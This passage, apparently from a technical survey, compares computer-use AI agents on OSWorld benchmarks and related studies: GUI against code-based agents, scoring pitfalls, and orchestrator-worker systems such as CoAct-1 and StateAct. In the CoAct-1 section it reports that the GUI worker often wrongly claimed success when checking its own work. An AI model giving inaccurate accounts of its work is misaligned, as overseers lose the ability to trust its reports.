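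The size of the rise is somewhat uncertain. The same board has a second entry for Opus 5 at maximum effort, with a binary score of 31.43% and a partial score of 68.31%, and no explanation for the difference. A revision of the benchmark may account for part of it. According to Steel.dev, the release of 8 August 2026 changed both tasks and grading from the June release. With the lower score, the improvement since Opus 4.8 is about 11 points instead of 24.

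The two metrics can also rank the same model's settings differently. In the upper set of entries, Opus 5 finished 36.89% of tasks at high effort and 33.33% at the next level up, while its partial score, which gives credit for passed checks, rose from 68.92% to 73.11%.

Simular's agent Sai finished 28.25% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, according to Steel.dev, and its partial score was 73.0%. In an August newspaper article, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) mistakenly reported the partial score as a "73% success rate" and wrote that companies could hand over roughly three-quarters of such tasks without human intervention. The scores that Cross compared with Sai's, 70.57% for Opus 5 and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol, are also partial scores.

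Sai's result is still interesting because of its low cost. Simular, which also co-authored the benchmark, reported that Sai cost $15.70 per task. That works out to about $56 per finished task, less than a sixth of what Opus 4.8 cost per finished task in June.

### What else is in a score

Results for the newest models are mostly on yet another version, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3%, which is a partial score on an "offline set" of the tasks, with no binary score beside it. Anthropic's table also lists Opus 5.5 at 87.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%.

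These numbers do not continue the OSWorld 2.0 series. Two models appear in both, and both scored higher on the newer version.

| Model | OSWorld 2.0, August release (partial) | OSWorld 2.1, offline set (partial) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9%, with modified tasks and grading | 83.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6%, offline subset | 79.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2%, offline subset | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 81.5% |
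| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3% |

Fable 5.2 scores 5.8 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the same version of the test. The gap between Fable 5.2's 89.3% and Fable 5.1's 77.9% is more than 11 points, but those scores come from different versions.

GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the OpenAI model in this table, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better computer use. On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of professional work, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. That benchmark measures something broader than operating a desktop. Agents can use shell commands, code and programming interfaces throughout, and *OSWORLD 2.0* notes that only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam name graphical software as the main tool.

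Even on the same release of the benchmark, testers make choices that affect the score. Google reported the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon, while Anthropic reported an average of five for Opus 5. Testers have also used different language models to grade some of the checkpoints. The benchmark team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June, and Anthropic later used Opus 4.8. Groups that test under similar conditions can get similar scores. Anthropic reported a partial score of 70.6% for Opus 5, and OpenAI listed 70.2% for the same model in its launch table.

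The measured gap between two models can depend heavily on the step budget. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, GPT-5.5 has a partial score of 46.7% and Opus 4.7 has 20.3% when each is limited to 150 steps. With 500 steps, the scores are 49.5% and 49.1%. Part of the reason is that GPT-5.5 batched its actions and Opus 4.7, in these runs, did not, so GPT-5.5 could take many more actions within 150 steps. The same effect complicates comparisons between GUI-only and hybrid agents.

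Fewer steps don't guarantee a shorter wait, because a single step can include a few seconds or several minutes of thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

The harness may matter more than any of these. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic first reported a score of 79.6% on OSWorld-Verified for Claude Mythos Preview, and later 85.4% with a revised harness. That difference of almost six points is more than twice the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the official board.

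WeaveBench, a 2026 benchmark for agents that combine the GUI with a command line, gives a more extreme case. In its runtime comparison, the model stays the same and the harness around it changes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 41.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and 13.2% in Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's. The model had presumably learned to work with tools like those in Claude Code, so the gap may reflect how well the model and harness fit together more than which harness is better. This threefold difference is larger than most differences between models, so a company that connects Opus 4.7 to its own harness has little reason to expect a score of 41.2%.

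### Judging the run as well as the result

The scripts that check agents' work also make mistakes. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five web, office and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures. The verdict was wrong in 15.3% of them. In most of these, the agent had succeeded but the script marked the run as a failure, for example because the agent had found a valid alternative. In the rest, the task itself was broken.

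Scoring errors at this rate would considerably lower the score of an agent that fails most of its tasks. The effect is smaller in absolute terms near the top of OSWorld-Verified. If 15.3% of Claude Fable 5's failures there were scoring errors, its score would rise from 86.0% to about 88.1%, though the rate on that benchmark may be quite different. Qian looked only at failures, so the audit doesn't estimate how often a script passes an agent that should have failed.

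WeaveBench provides some evidence about those undeserved passes. Its judge reads the whole run and considers how the agent got its result, as well as the result itself. GPT-5.5 scores 33.3% under this judge, compared with 53.5% when only its output is judged. The judge can be wrong too, and it may object to methods that a user would accept. But the 20-point drop is much larger than the correction that Qian's audit would suggest in the other direction.

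*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) applies a similar idea to tasks in the style of the original OSWorld. It divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, about nine per task, and language models judge whether the agent meets each one along the way. This is based on more than 67,000 human annotations. One purpose is to help developers, because an agent that types the wrong text needs a different fix from one that clicks in the wrong place.

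Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, which gives credit for subgoals reached during the run, and 83.4% on OSWorld, which checks the final result. On OSWorld 2.0, the partial-credit score is always at least as high as the share of finished tasks. OSWorld-Pro's score can be lower because an agent can miss a subgoal and still end up with the right file, perhaps because it took a shortcut or because the final script doesn't check that part of the work. Errors by the judges and differences between the two sets of tasks could also contribute to the gap. Missing a subgoal doesn't hurt the user if it was an unnecessary detour, but an agent that doesn't check the hotel total before pressing Submit could submit a wrong number.

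## When does code beat clicking, and when does it not?

The two main arguments for letting an agent write code are that code takes fewer actions, leaving fewer chances for mistakes, and that it can read information a screenshot leaves out. Both are partly right. But when researchers tested clicking and code on the same tasks, the results ranged from a 35-point lead for clicking to a small lead for code. Much depended on what the researchers allowed the code agent to do and how they chose the tasks.

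### Fewer actions, fewer chances to err

Suppose that copying the five receipts into the spreadsheet takes 30 actions with the mouse and keyboard but only 10 with code. If each action succeeds with probability $p$ and any failure ruins the task, the agent completes a task of $n$ actions with probability $p^n$. At a success rate of 98% per action,

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.545, \qquad 0.98^{10} \approx 0.817.$$

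The agent would finish the job 54.5% of the time by clicking and 81.7% of the time by writing code, even though each action is equally likely to succeed.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the agent never recovers from one, and that an action in code is as likely to succeed as a click. None of these is true of real agents.

Agents recover from some errors. A new screenshot may show that a click missed, and a script that crashes returns an error message. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate is 99% per action. It then finishes 74.0% of the 30-action jobs and 90.4% of the 10-action jobs, so the gap shrinks from 27 points to 16.

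Errors also cluster in particular tasks. An agent that can't find a hidden setting will fail every task that needs it, however short. If half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 4% risk of error at each action, the average success rate per action is still 98%, but the agent now completes 64.7% of the long tasks and 83.2% of the short ones.

Finally, a script can do more than a click, so it has more ways to go wrong. If each click succeeds 98% of the time, three clicks in a row succeed about 94.1% of the time ($0.98^3 \approx 0.941$), so a single code action that replaces them is more reliable only if it fails less than about 5.9% of the time. A script's mistakes may also do more damage, since an error inside a loop can spoil every row of a sheet, while a misplaced click typically spoils one cell.

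Some evidence suggests that giving a GUI agent a shorter route saves time but prevents few failures. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a GUI-only agent step-by-step instructions for 176 tasks, including menu paths and the order of actions. The agent took fewer unnecessary actions, and its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds. Its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task.

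*A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) kept the agent and tasks fixed and changed only the release of the application, which the agent operated by writing code. On QGIS, a mapping program, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 33% of the tasks with the oldest release and 65% with the newest. On tasks it could solve in every release, the average number of operations fell from 30.4 to 21.2. Fewer actions may explain part of this improvement, but DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 41% to 69% on the same releases while using 4% more operations. The newer QGIS also has clearer descriptions of its functions and more ready-made operations for common goals, which probably helped both models choose the right action.

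### What a screenshot leaves out

Suppose cell B7 of the expense spreadsheet shows 1,240. The cell may contain the number 1240 or a formula that adds the five receipts above it. The two look the same on the screen, but only the formula will update if the employee later corrects a hotel bill.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, state this problem formally. Let $s$ be the program state. A screenshot is $f_{\text{render}}(s)$, the picture that the software draws from that state, while code returns $g(s)$, the answer to some query about it. Rendering is not injective, which means that different states can produce the same picture:

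$$s_1 \neq s_2 \quad \text{but} \quad f_{\text{render}}(s_1) = f_{\text{render}}(s_2).$$

Here, cell B7 contains the number in $s_1$ and the formula in $s_2$. If the employee asked for a total that updates itself, only $s_2$ is a success. Any rule that scores success from this picture alone must score both states the same, so it is wrong about one of them. Better vision can't help, because the two states look identical in the picture.

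However, this proof covers only a single screenshot, and an agent can take another one. If it clicks on B7, the formula bar shows what the cell contains. This takes an extra action, and the agent has to suspect that there is something to find. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a GUI can often reveal such content in a few steps, but they claim that small misreadings add up over hundreds of steps, so code should help most on long tasks.

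Code gives a partial view too. In the paper's example, a Python call on cell B7 returns the formula rather than the total the user sees. The agent has to know which file to open and which property to request, and the file on disk may be out of date if someone is editing it.

There is some evidence from grading that screenshots hide real mistakes. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared people's verdicts on 120 finished runs with those of two automatic graders. A script that read the application's state agreed with the people on 113 runs. A language model that read the agent's action record and a selection of screenshots agreed on 95. Many of the errors were tiny on the screen, such as two words typed into one cell instead of two neighbouring cells. An agent that checks its own work from screenshots faces much the same difficulty.

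Reading an application's state also helps agents that work entirely by commands. When Wu and colleagues told such an agent not to use the commands that read the state, but let it keep all the editing commands, its success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. The agent had no screenshots either, so the 12-point drop measures the value of having any way to see the results of its actions.

The argument doesn't apply when the user cares about how the result looks, as with a poster layout, a photo edit or the appearance of a chart. Wei and colleagues had to exclude 17 tasks from their benchmark because scripts couldn't fully check them. For instance, a script can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but may not be able to tell whether it visibly joins the right two boxes. Scripts also can't easily reach the state of some software, such as a dialog that responds only to a click. This may partly explain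 why Claude Opus 4.8 with only a shell had a partial score of 45.9% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 54.8% for the same model working from screenshots.

### 440 tasks, done both ways

To compare clicking and code fairly, researchers need tasks that both kinds of agent can attempt from the same starting point and under the same checks. Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark of 440 such tasks in 18 desktop applications. They rewrote each instruction to describe only the desired result, without mentioning menus or commands, and removed tasks that made sense only for clicking or only for code.

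Each agent had to stay within its own interface. The GUI agents saw screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard, and they weren't allowed to open a terminal, even by clicking on it. The command-line agents had to use CLI-Anything, an open-source project that gives agents sets of commands for controlling desktop applications. They could use the shell to find these commands and inspect files, but they weren't allowed to change files with their own code, such as a Python script. If no suitable command existed, they had to declare the task infeasible.

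The best GUI agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks in an average of 456 seconds. The best command-line agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, completed 48.2% in 188 seconds. This comparison understates the lead for clicking, because the command-line agent had the newer model. GPT-5.4 completed 24.3% of the tasks by command line. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% by GUI and also 24.3% by command line.

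Most of the command-line failures happened because the agent didn't have the commands it needed. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the checking scripts tested. In one task, the agent had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity, a sound editor. Every GUI agent did this through the visible menus, but every command-line agent failed because the available commands couldn't reliably create the labels in the saved project.

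By contrast, the command-line agents did better when the task was to draw a four-page diagram with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. All of them succeeded by adding the pages and shapes directly. The GUI agents had to place and label each shape through the interface, and they ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

Zhou and colleagues then had Codex read the checking scripts and add or repair commands until the command set could satisfy every condition. With these commands, the same GPT-5.5 agent completed 69.3% of the tasks, ten points more than the best GUI agent. This figure is an upper bound for the repaired command sets, because the repairs used information about how the tasks would be graded. A company deploying such an agent doesn't know in advance which commands its work will require. Still, the result shows that the model could use the commands once they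 existed, so the original 48.2% reflects the shortcomings of CLI-Anything more than those of command lines in general.

The extra commands helped on only some kinds of task. The agent's score rose from 22.4% to 81.6% on tasks with note-taking and reference software, but fell slightly on spreadsheets and text documents. Those two drops total about five tasks and may be due to chance. The score on web tasks stayed at 35.3%, far below the GUI agent's 88.2%, although there were only about 17 of these tasks.

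### Agents that can write their own code

An ordinary code-writing agent has much more freedom than the ones in that experiment. If there is no command for adding a label, it can write a script to add one. Two other comparisons allowed this, and the gap was small in both.

Wei and colleagues chose 343 tasks in 14 applications that an agent could reasonably do from a command line. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code with Bash, Python and CLI-Anything, completed 67.2% of them in an average of 141 seconds. The same model completed 73.0% through the GUI but took 622 seconds. GPT-5.4, also using the GUI, completed 75.2% in 288 seconds.

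With the same model, clicking scored 5.8 points higher but took more than four times as long. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The difference in speed is far too large to be due to chance. At these rates, Sonnet 4.6 would complete about 17 tasks per hour with code and about 4 by clicking, though someone would still have to find and fix the failures.

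In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the second comparison by running GPT-5.5 on the original OSWorld tasks, which were designed for agents that look at a screen. One version of the agent saw only screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard. The other never saw the screen and worked through the shell and code, controlling the browser through an automation interface. The command-line version passed 79.1% of the tasks and the vision version 77.3%, a difference of only six or seven tasks.

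This rerun is also a rough test of the argument about fewer actions. The command-line agent averaged 14.3 steps per task and the vision agent 29.0. If every step had the same independent chance of success, the vision agent's 77.3% pass rate over 29 steps would imply about 99.1% per step. Over 14.3 steps, that would give a pass rate of 88%, nine points more than the command-line agent achieved. The prediction is only approximate because steps in the two channels are not the same unit, but halving the number of steps helped much less than the formula predicts.

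### Tasks chosen to need both

The results look very different on WeaveBench's own tasks, where Li and colleagues tested four models with the GUI alone, the command line alone, and both.

| Tools available | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI only | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Command line only | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 35.1% | 33.3% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

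Li and colleagues included a task only if it required both channels, so an agent with one channel can do part of each task but can't finish it. In one task, the agent has to notice a burst of errors on a monitoring dashboard, edit a server's configuration file, and check the dashboard again. Others involve playing a game to find a bug and then correcting the source code. The low scores therefore don't show that single-channel agents are nearly useless.

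Every WeaveBench task requires the agent to submit both structured data and screenshots as evidence. In 11 of the 114 tasks, this is the only listed reason why one channel isn't enough. A user who wanted just the finished work might not care about the screenshots. The harness may also partly explain the low GUI-only scores. Li and colleagues report that screenshots filled the model's context before the tasks ended. Other harnesses reduce this problem by deleting or summarising old images.

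On benchmarks where most tasks can be done either way, a second channel adds much less. Li and colleagues cite two earlier examples: agents scored 70.7% with the GUI alone and 75.1% with both channels on MCPWorld, and 40.1% and 43.3% on OSWorld-MCP.

Task selection can also favour one side. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested phone agents on 45 tasks designed to suit a command line. It reports that all three shell-only agents beat all three GUI agents, and that the best of them, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, completed 68.9% of the tasks. No GUI agent completed more than 11% of the tasks that involved several apps. These results are evidence that the command line has real strengths, but not of how often a typical user would benefit from them.

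### Why the results disagree

The table below shows the comparisons that used the same model in both channels.

| Comparison | Model | What the command-line agent could use | GUI | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 440 tasks | GPT-5.4 | CLI-Anything commands only | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 440 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | CLI-Anything commands only | 49.1% | 25.2% |
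| Wei and colleagues, 343 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | CLI-Anything, Bash and Python | 73.0% | 67.2% |
| Li and colleagues, OSWorld rerun | GPT-5.5 | Shell, code and browser automation | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Li and colleagues, WeaveBench tasks | GPT-5.5 | Shell, code and browser tools | 0.8% | 2.6% |

The restriction to ready-made commands seems to matter most. Two of these studies tested Sonnet 4.6, and the 440 tasks come largely from the same pool as the 343. Sonnet's GUI score was 24 points lower on the 440 than on the 343, and its command-line score was 42 points lower. Some of the extra command-line drop may be because Wei and colleagues picked tasks suited to a command line.

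Wu and colleagues isolated the effect more cleanly by testing DeepSeek V4 Flash on 368 tasks in eight applications and changing only the programmatic interface. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts passed. The model solved 17.4% of tasks with CLI-Anything commands and 68.5% when it could write code against each application's own programming interface. Missing commands accounted for 98.7% of the CLI-Anything failures.

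A fixed set of commands can sometimes be better than free code. Wu and colleagues also built a much larger command set by probing the running applications and keeping only commands whose effects survived saving and reopening the file. With these, the model solved 72.3% of the tasks and used about a quarter as many tokens as with free code. Adding ten commands for common goals, such as creating a complete map layout, raised the score to 74.5%. Free code remained ahead in Blender and FreeCAD, two 3D design programs where many operations depend on what the user has already selected or linked. A good set of commands can save the agent a lot of work, but if the agent has no other way to act, it can't complete tasks that need a missing command.

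Results also depend on the model. With the same restricted commands, GPT-5.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4. Newer models have also become much better at clicking, and most of the models in these comparisons are one or more generations behind those of late 2026. In a more recent test, *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) gave a Gemini Flash model the same operations either as on-screen buttons or as text commands. The four tasks involved moving through 3D scenes and marking objects in scans and videos. Buttons and commands scored within four points of each other, and each was ahead on two tasks. This is good evidence that a capable model loses little by clicking when the operations are identical. It is weaker evidence about office software, where the menus and the programming interface often offer different operations.

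Most of these comparisons change the harness even when they keep the same model. The command-line agents ran in products such as Codex and Claude Code, with their own instructions and tools, while the GUI agents ran in a simpler screenshot loop. Since the harness alone can change a model's WeaveBench score threefold, a gap of a few points between channels may have nothing to do with code or clicking.

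Finally, the graders differ. Zhou and colleagues and Wei and colleagues used fixed scripts to check the final state. For the OSWorld rerun, Li and colleagues replaced the scripts with a language-model judge that could inspect the machine and accept any genuine route to the goal. The judge credited some file-based successes that the scripts miss and rejected some image edits that they wrongly accept. Li and colleagues note that it may underrate the vision agent on impossible tasks, where the agent has to report that the goal can't be reached. This could account for some of the 1.8-point difference.

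### Which work suits which channel

The application is a poor predictor of whether code or clicking will work better. In the 440-task benchmark, the best GUI agent beat the best command-line agent on presentations (78.1% to 46.9%) but lost to it on text documents (51.3% to 64.1%). In the OSWorld rerun, the agent with free code instead did better on presentations (89.4% to 82.6%), and the vision agent did better on text documents (87.0% to 78.3%).

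An agent with vision doesn't always do better, even at image editing. On the OSWorld tasks in GIMP, a photo editor, the agent without vision passed 57.7% and the vision agent 42.3%. The gap is only about four tasks, out of about 26. It is probably because many edits have exact parameters, such as a new width or a brightness value, which a script can apply without looking at the picture. That wouldn't apply to matching a colour by eye or judging whether a layout looks balanced.

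The type of operation is a more useful guide to whether code or clicking works better. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate training examples for hybrid agents by steering batch, precise and high-volume operations towards commands, and operations that depend on layout or the state of the interface towards the GUI. After training on such examples, a small, 9-billion-parameter model gained 16.8 points on OSWorld compared with GUI-only work and used 57% fewer steps. The training may account for part of that gain.

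Code works well when the result is structured data that the agent can access. Examples include renaming a hundred files, calculating totals over thousands of rows, and building a diagram from a list of parts and connections. Code also works well for business systems with good programming interfaces. *CUAWright* (2026) cites a study in which an agent with a terminal and a file system outperformed GUI agents on such systems.

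Clicking works better when the application has no suitable commands, when an action takes effect only through the interface, or when the user will judge the result by its appearance. The operations that WeaveBench lists as needing a GUI include finding a fault that appears only when the screen is drawn, adjusting a colour to match what is visible, and playing a game in real time. Those it lists for the command line include reading system logs, tracing a crash in a program, and intercepting data sent to a web page.

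Code is more consistently better than clicking on speed than on success rate. The command-line agent was faster in every same-model comparison that recorded time, by anywhere from 15% to more than a factor of four. Some of this difference could come from agents that gave up early because they lacked a command. But when Zhou and colleagues supplied the missing commands, GPT-5.5 succeeded more often and also finished faster, averaging 163 seconds instead of 188.

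In the employee's expense report, a script is the natural way to copy figures from PDFs with readable text, especially if there are fifty receipts instead of five. A photographed receipt requires a model that can read images, whether the agent enters the amount by clicking or with code. The expense page has no programming interface, so the agent has to click through it or use code to control the browser. If the page rejects the claim with a message that appears only on the screen, an agent that can't see the page may not find out.

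## How do orchestrator-worker systems divide a task?

An orchestrator-worker system can give the expense report's PDFs to one agent and its web form to another. In CoAct-1, from 2025, an orchestrator sends each sub-task to either a programmer or a GUI operator. In StateAct, from July 2026, the main agent writes code itself and calls a GUI worker only for what code can't do. Both systems beat the agents their developers compared them with, but each changed the tools and the number of agents together, so it takes some work to find out which change helped.

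### CoAct-1: an orchestrator that never touches the machine

Song and colleagues built CoAct-1 from three OpenAI models. The orchestrator is o3, a reasoning model. The programmer, which writes the code, is the smaller o4-mini, and the same model also summarises the programmer's work. The GUI operator is computer-use-preview, which OpenAI trained to operate screens.

A run starts with the user's request and a screenshot. The orchestrator describes what is on the screen, writes a plan that lists every file name and other detail the user specified, and hands one sub-task to one worker. The orchestrator cannot use the mouse, keyboard or terminal itself, and it gets at most 15 rounds per task.

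The programmer receives a written description of its sub-task, including context such as file paths. It writes a script in Bash or Python, and an interpreter runs the script on the machine and returns the output or error message. The programmer can then revise the script and rerun it, for up to 20 rounds. The GUI operator works in the usual screenshot loop, one action at a time, for up to 25 actions. The orchestrator could therefore use up to 15 × 25 = 375 GUI actions on one task, but every run stopped before 150 steps.

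When a worker stops, the summariser condenses its log. The template for the programmer's summary has two to four lines on what happened, followed by the commands, output excerpts, changed files, any errors and whatever still needs checking. The orchestrator adds the summary to its memory, which otherwise holds only the user's goal and the earlier summaries and screenshots. The harness then wipes the worker's memory so details of one job don't distract it during the next. The two workers never see each other's records.

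The GUI operator's report comes with a final screenshot, but the programmer's doesn't. A screenshot would often be misleading anyway, because a spreadsheet window can keep showing the old contents after a script has changed the file. The orchestrator is therefore instructed to have the GUI operator reopen the file, and then to judge the result itself from the new screenshot. It must not leave the checking to the GUI operator, which often wrongly reported success when it checked its own work.

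### How much each part of CoAct-1 contributed

CoAct-1 completed 60.76% of the tasks in OSWorld, compared with 55.98% for Agent S2.5, the best earlier system in the comparison. On WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks, it completed 52.5%, compared with 29.8% for the older Agent S2. Newer agents have since passed these scores, and Agent S3 did so on OSWorld before Song and colleagues presented the CoAct-1 paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. CoAct-1 is still useful to study because its developers tested it with each worker removed.

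| OSWorld tasks | Programmer only | GUI operator only | Full CoAct-1 | Agent S2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office programs | 40.9% | 43.5% | 64.8% | 54.2% |
| Browser, email and video | 16.2% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| GIMP and VS Code | 53.1% | 69.4% | 71.8% | 75.4% |
| Operating system | 62.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Several applications | 29.6% | 35.7% | 47.9% | 44.1% |
| All | 35.7% | 50.7% | 60.8% | 56.0% |

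The programmer helped most with office work, where it raised the score by 21 points, or about 22 of the 104 tasks. On spreadsheets alone, the full system reached 70.2%. Code gave no visible benefit on operating-system tasks, although scripts might be expected to help there. The version without a programmer completed one more of the 24 tasks, a difference too small to show that code was harmful. CoAct-1 trailed Agent S2.5 in GIMP and VS Code, although it did well in VS Code alone (78.3%).

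On the tasks it passed, CoAct-1 averaged 10.15 steps, compared with 15.22 for GTA1 and 14.90 for UI-TARS. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to code, but in their own test without the programmer, the system averaged 11.20 steps, which suggests that the scripts saved only about one step per task. The averages are also hard to compare between systems because each covers only the tasks that system passed. OpenAI's GUI model by itself averaged 6.14 steps, probably because the 31% of tasks it passed were mostly easy.

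The orchestrator may have raised CoAct-1's score more than the programmer did. The same GUI model completed 31.4% of the tasks alone and 50.7% as the system's only worker. If that GUI-only version kept the orchestrator, as seems likely from its score, having a stronger model plan and check the work added about 19 points, and the programmer added another 10.

Results with different models support the same conclusion. With o4-mini instead of o3 as the orchestrator, CoAct-1 completed 43.4% of the tasks, fewer than the version without a programmer. With the programmer upgraded from o4-mini to o3, it completed 58.7%, two points lower than with the original models, which is within the noise for a test of this size.

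Some of CoAct-1's failures are ordinary reasoning mistakes. In one task, the user wanted the cursor to stay in VS Code's debug console during debugging. The programmer agent searched the settings for "debug" and "console" but did not realize that the right setting concerns what happens when a program stops at a breakpoint. In another, the user wanted to hide certain folders, and the programmer agent changed the settings for the current project instead of the user's general settings.

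Other failures come from the division of labour. If the GUI operator mistypes a value in a spreadsheet cell and then scrolls down, the orchestrator may accept the work because it sees only the last screenshot, where the wrong cell is out of view. The orchestrator also sometimes guessed what an unopened website contained and told the GUI operator to use things that weren't there. Song and colleagues then told the orchestrator to verify more often and to cross-check the workers' results against each other.

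### StateAct: code by default, clicks on request

CoAct-1's orchestrator treats its two workers roughly as equals. Yang and colleagues instead built StateAct around a main agent that writes code, arguing that a screenshot shows only part of the program state. This agent has a shell, Python, a file editor and a viewer for image files, but it can't use a mouse or keyboard or see the live screen.

The main agent first finds out where the applications keep their data. It may already know where a mail program stores messages. If not, it searches the disk and looks inside the application's databases. For the expense task, it would look for the receipts in the mail program's files instead of opening the inbox.

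The orchestrator calls the GUI worker only for sub-tasks that are "irreducibly visual". A sub-task qualifies if the agent searches and can't find a way to reach the target through files, application data or a web page's structure, or if the result depends on an action that exists only on the screen, such as dragging a selection across a canvas or closing a dialog that scripts can't reach. A separate web worker handles websites by running JavaScript, reading the page's structure as text and clicking elements by their labels in the page's code. This worker could probably fill in the expense form without a screenshot.

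Each worker starts with an empty context, takes at most 50 turns per assignment and returns a short report. The main agent keeps its checklist outside the conversation, and the harness summarises old messages when the context fills up. Before the run ends, another agent inspects the saved result without seeing the main agent's account of its work. This agent can send the task back up to three times, but it misses most wrong values.

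On OSWorld 2.0, the main agent called the GUI worker in only 28 of the 108 tasks, and these calls made up 1.1% of its steps. It delegated more often to other workers, such as the one for websites. Only about 70 of its roughly 450 delegations can have gone to the GUI worker. Together, the workers averaged 98 turns per task, while the main agent averaged 57.

With Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct completed 26.9% of the tasks, compared with 20.6% for the same model in the benchmark's screenshot-based harness. This is a gain of 6.3 points, or about seven tasks. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.8 points, nearly as large as the gain. The partial score rose from 54.8% to 61.6%. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, StateAct raised the number of completed tasks only from nine to twelve, and the partial score barely changed (41.5% to 42.0%).

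The cost saving is more convincing. Yang and colleagues report that StateAct cost about $7.80 per task, roughly a ninth of the $72 that the benchmark's developers reported for Opus 4.8. StateAct's output was a little under half as long, so most of the saving must come from elsewhere, presumably from not sending the model a long series of screenshots. The exact ratio is uncertain, because *CUAWright* lists a cost of $31.40 for what appear to be the same Opus 4.8 runs, which would make StateAct's cost about a quarter of Opus 4.8's instead of a ninth.

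On the shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, StateAct completed 78.4%, only slightly more than the 77.3% the same model completed in a screenshot harness. The small difference is consistent with the argument that code-based access and careful memory matter mainly when a task involves many dependent steps. A simpler possible explanation is that a strong model has less room to improve on easier tasks.

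StateAct's harness never prompts the agent to consult the user, even when a task requires it. StateAct completed none of the six OSWorld 2.0 tasks of this type, while GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each completed one. Six tasks are too few to rank the systems, but the omission matters for tasks like filing an expense report with a missing receipt, where the agent would need to ask the user about it.

### Taking StateAct apart

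Yang and colleagues removed StateAct's components one at a time and also tried deeper delegation, where workers could call further workers.

| Version, all with Opus 4.8 | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Full StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| No final check | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| No checklist or summarising of old messages | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| Main agent controls the GUI, no GUI worker | 18.5% | 51.3% |
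| Shell only, with no workers or final check | 15.7% | 45.9% |
| Workers can call further workers | – | 57.6% |
| Copies of the whole system can call one another | – | 57.9% |

The rows on deeper delegation indicate how noisy the scores are. These versions used the extra depth on only 7 of the 108 tasks, and no call went more than one level deeper, so they behaved almost exactly like the original. Their partial scores were still about four points lower, so differences of that size can arise with little change in what the agents do. Removing the final check or the checklist lowered scores by no more than that, so this evidence does not clearly show that either component helps.

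Moving the GUI tool into the main agent lowered the score by ten points, a drop that is harder to attribute to noise. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence for acting on program state, but their test changes which agent holds the GUI tool, while the main agent can still write code. The main agent may have clicked where code would have been better, or screenshots may have displaced more useful information from its context. In either case, keeping the screen work in a separate worker seems to have helped this model.

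The shell-only version did worse than the same model working from screenshots. It lacked the GUI worker, the web worker and the final check, so it is unclear from this result which of the three mattered most.

The GUI worker takes only 1.1% of steps, but it can greatly affect the score because a rare sub-task, such as pressing Submit on the expense form, can decide whether the whole job succeeds. Yang and colleagues kept Opus 4.8 as the main agent and replaced the GUI worker with SFR-CUA, a 31-billion-parameter model from Salesforce. The partial score changed by about two points or less on four shorter desktop and phone benchmarks, but fell from 61.6% to 43.2% on OSWorld 2.0. If only the 28 tasks that had previously used the GUI worker were affected, they would have lost an average of 71 points each. That seems too much, so the weaker worker probably disrupted other tasks too, perhaps because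 its failures led the main agent to try more visual work.

Yang and colleagues also reviewed the 79 tasks that StateAct didn't finish perfectly and assigned most of them a main cause. The largest group was 38 reasoning errors, in which the agent misread the instruction or arrived at a wrong value. In 14 tasks, the final check accepted a result it could have rejected, such as one in the wrong location. Another 22 involved audio, video, real-time interaction or instructions with several reasonable readings, and 5 had no clear cause. The developers judged their own system, and a wrong value can have more than one cause, but the audit suggests that better clicking alone would fix few of these failures.

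### Rules for choosing a worker

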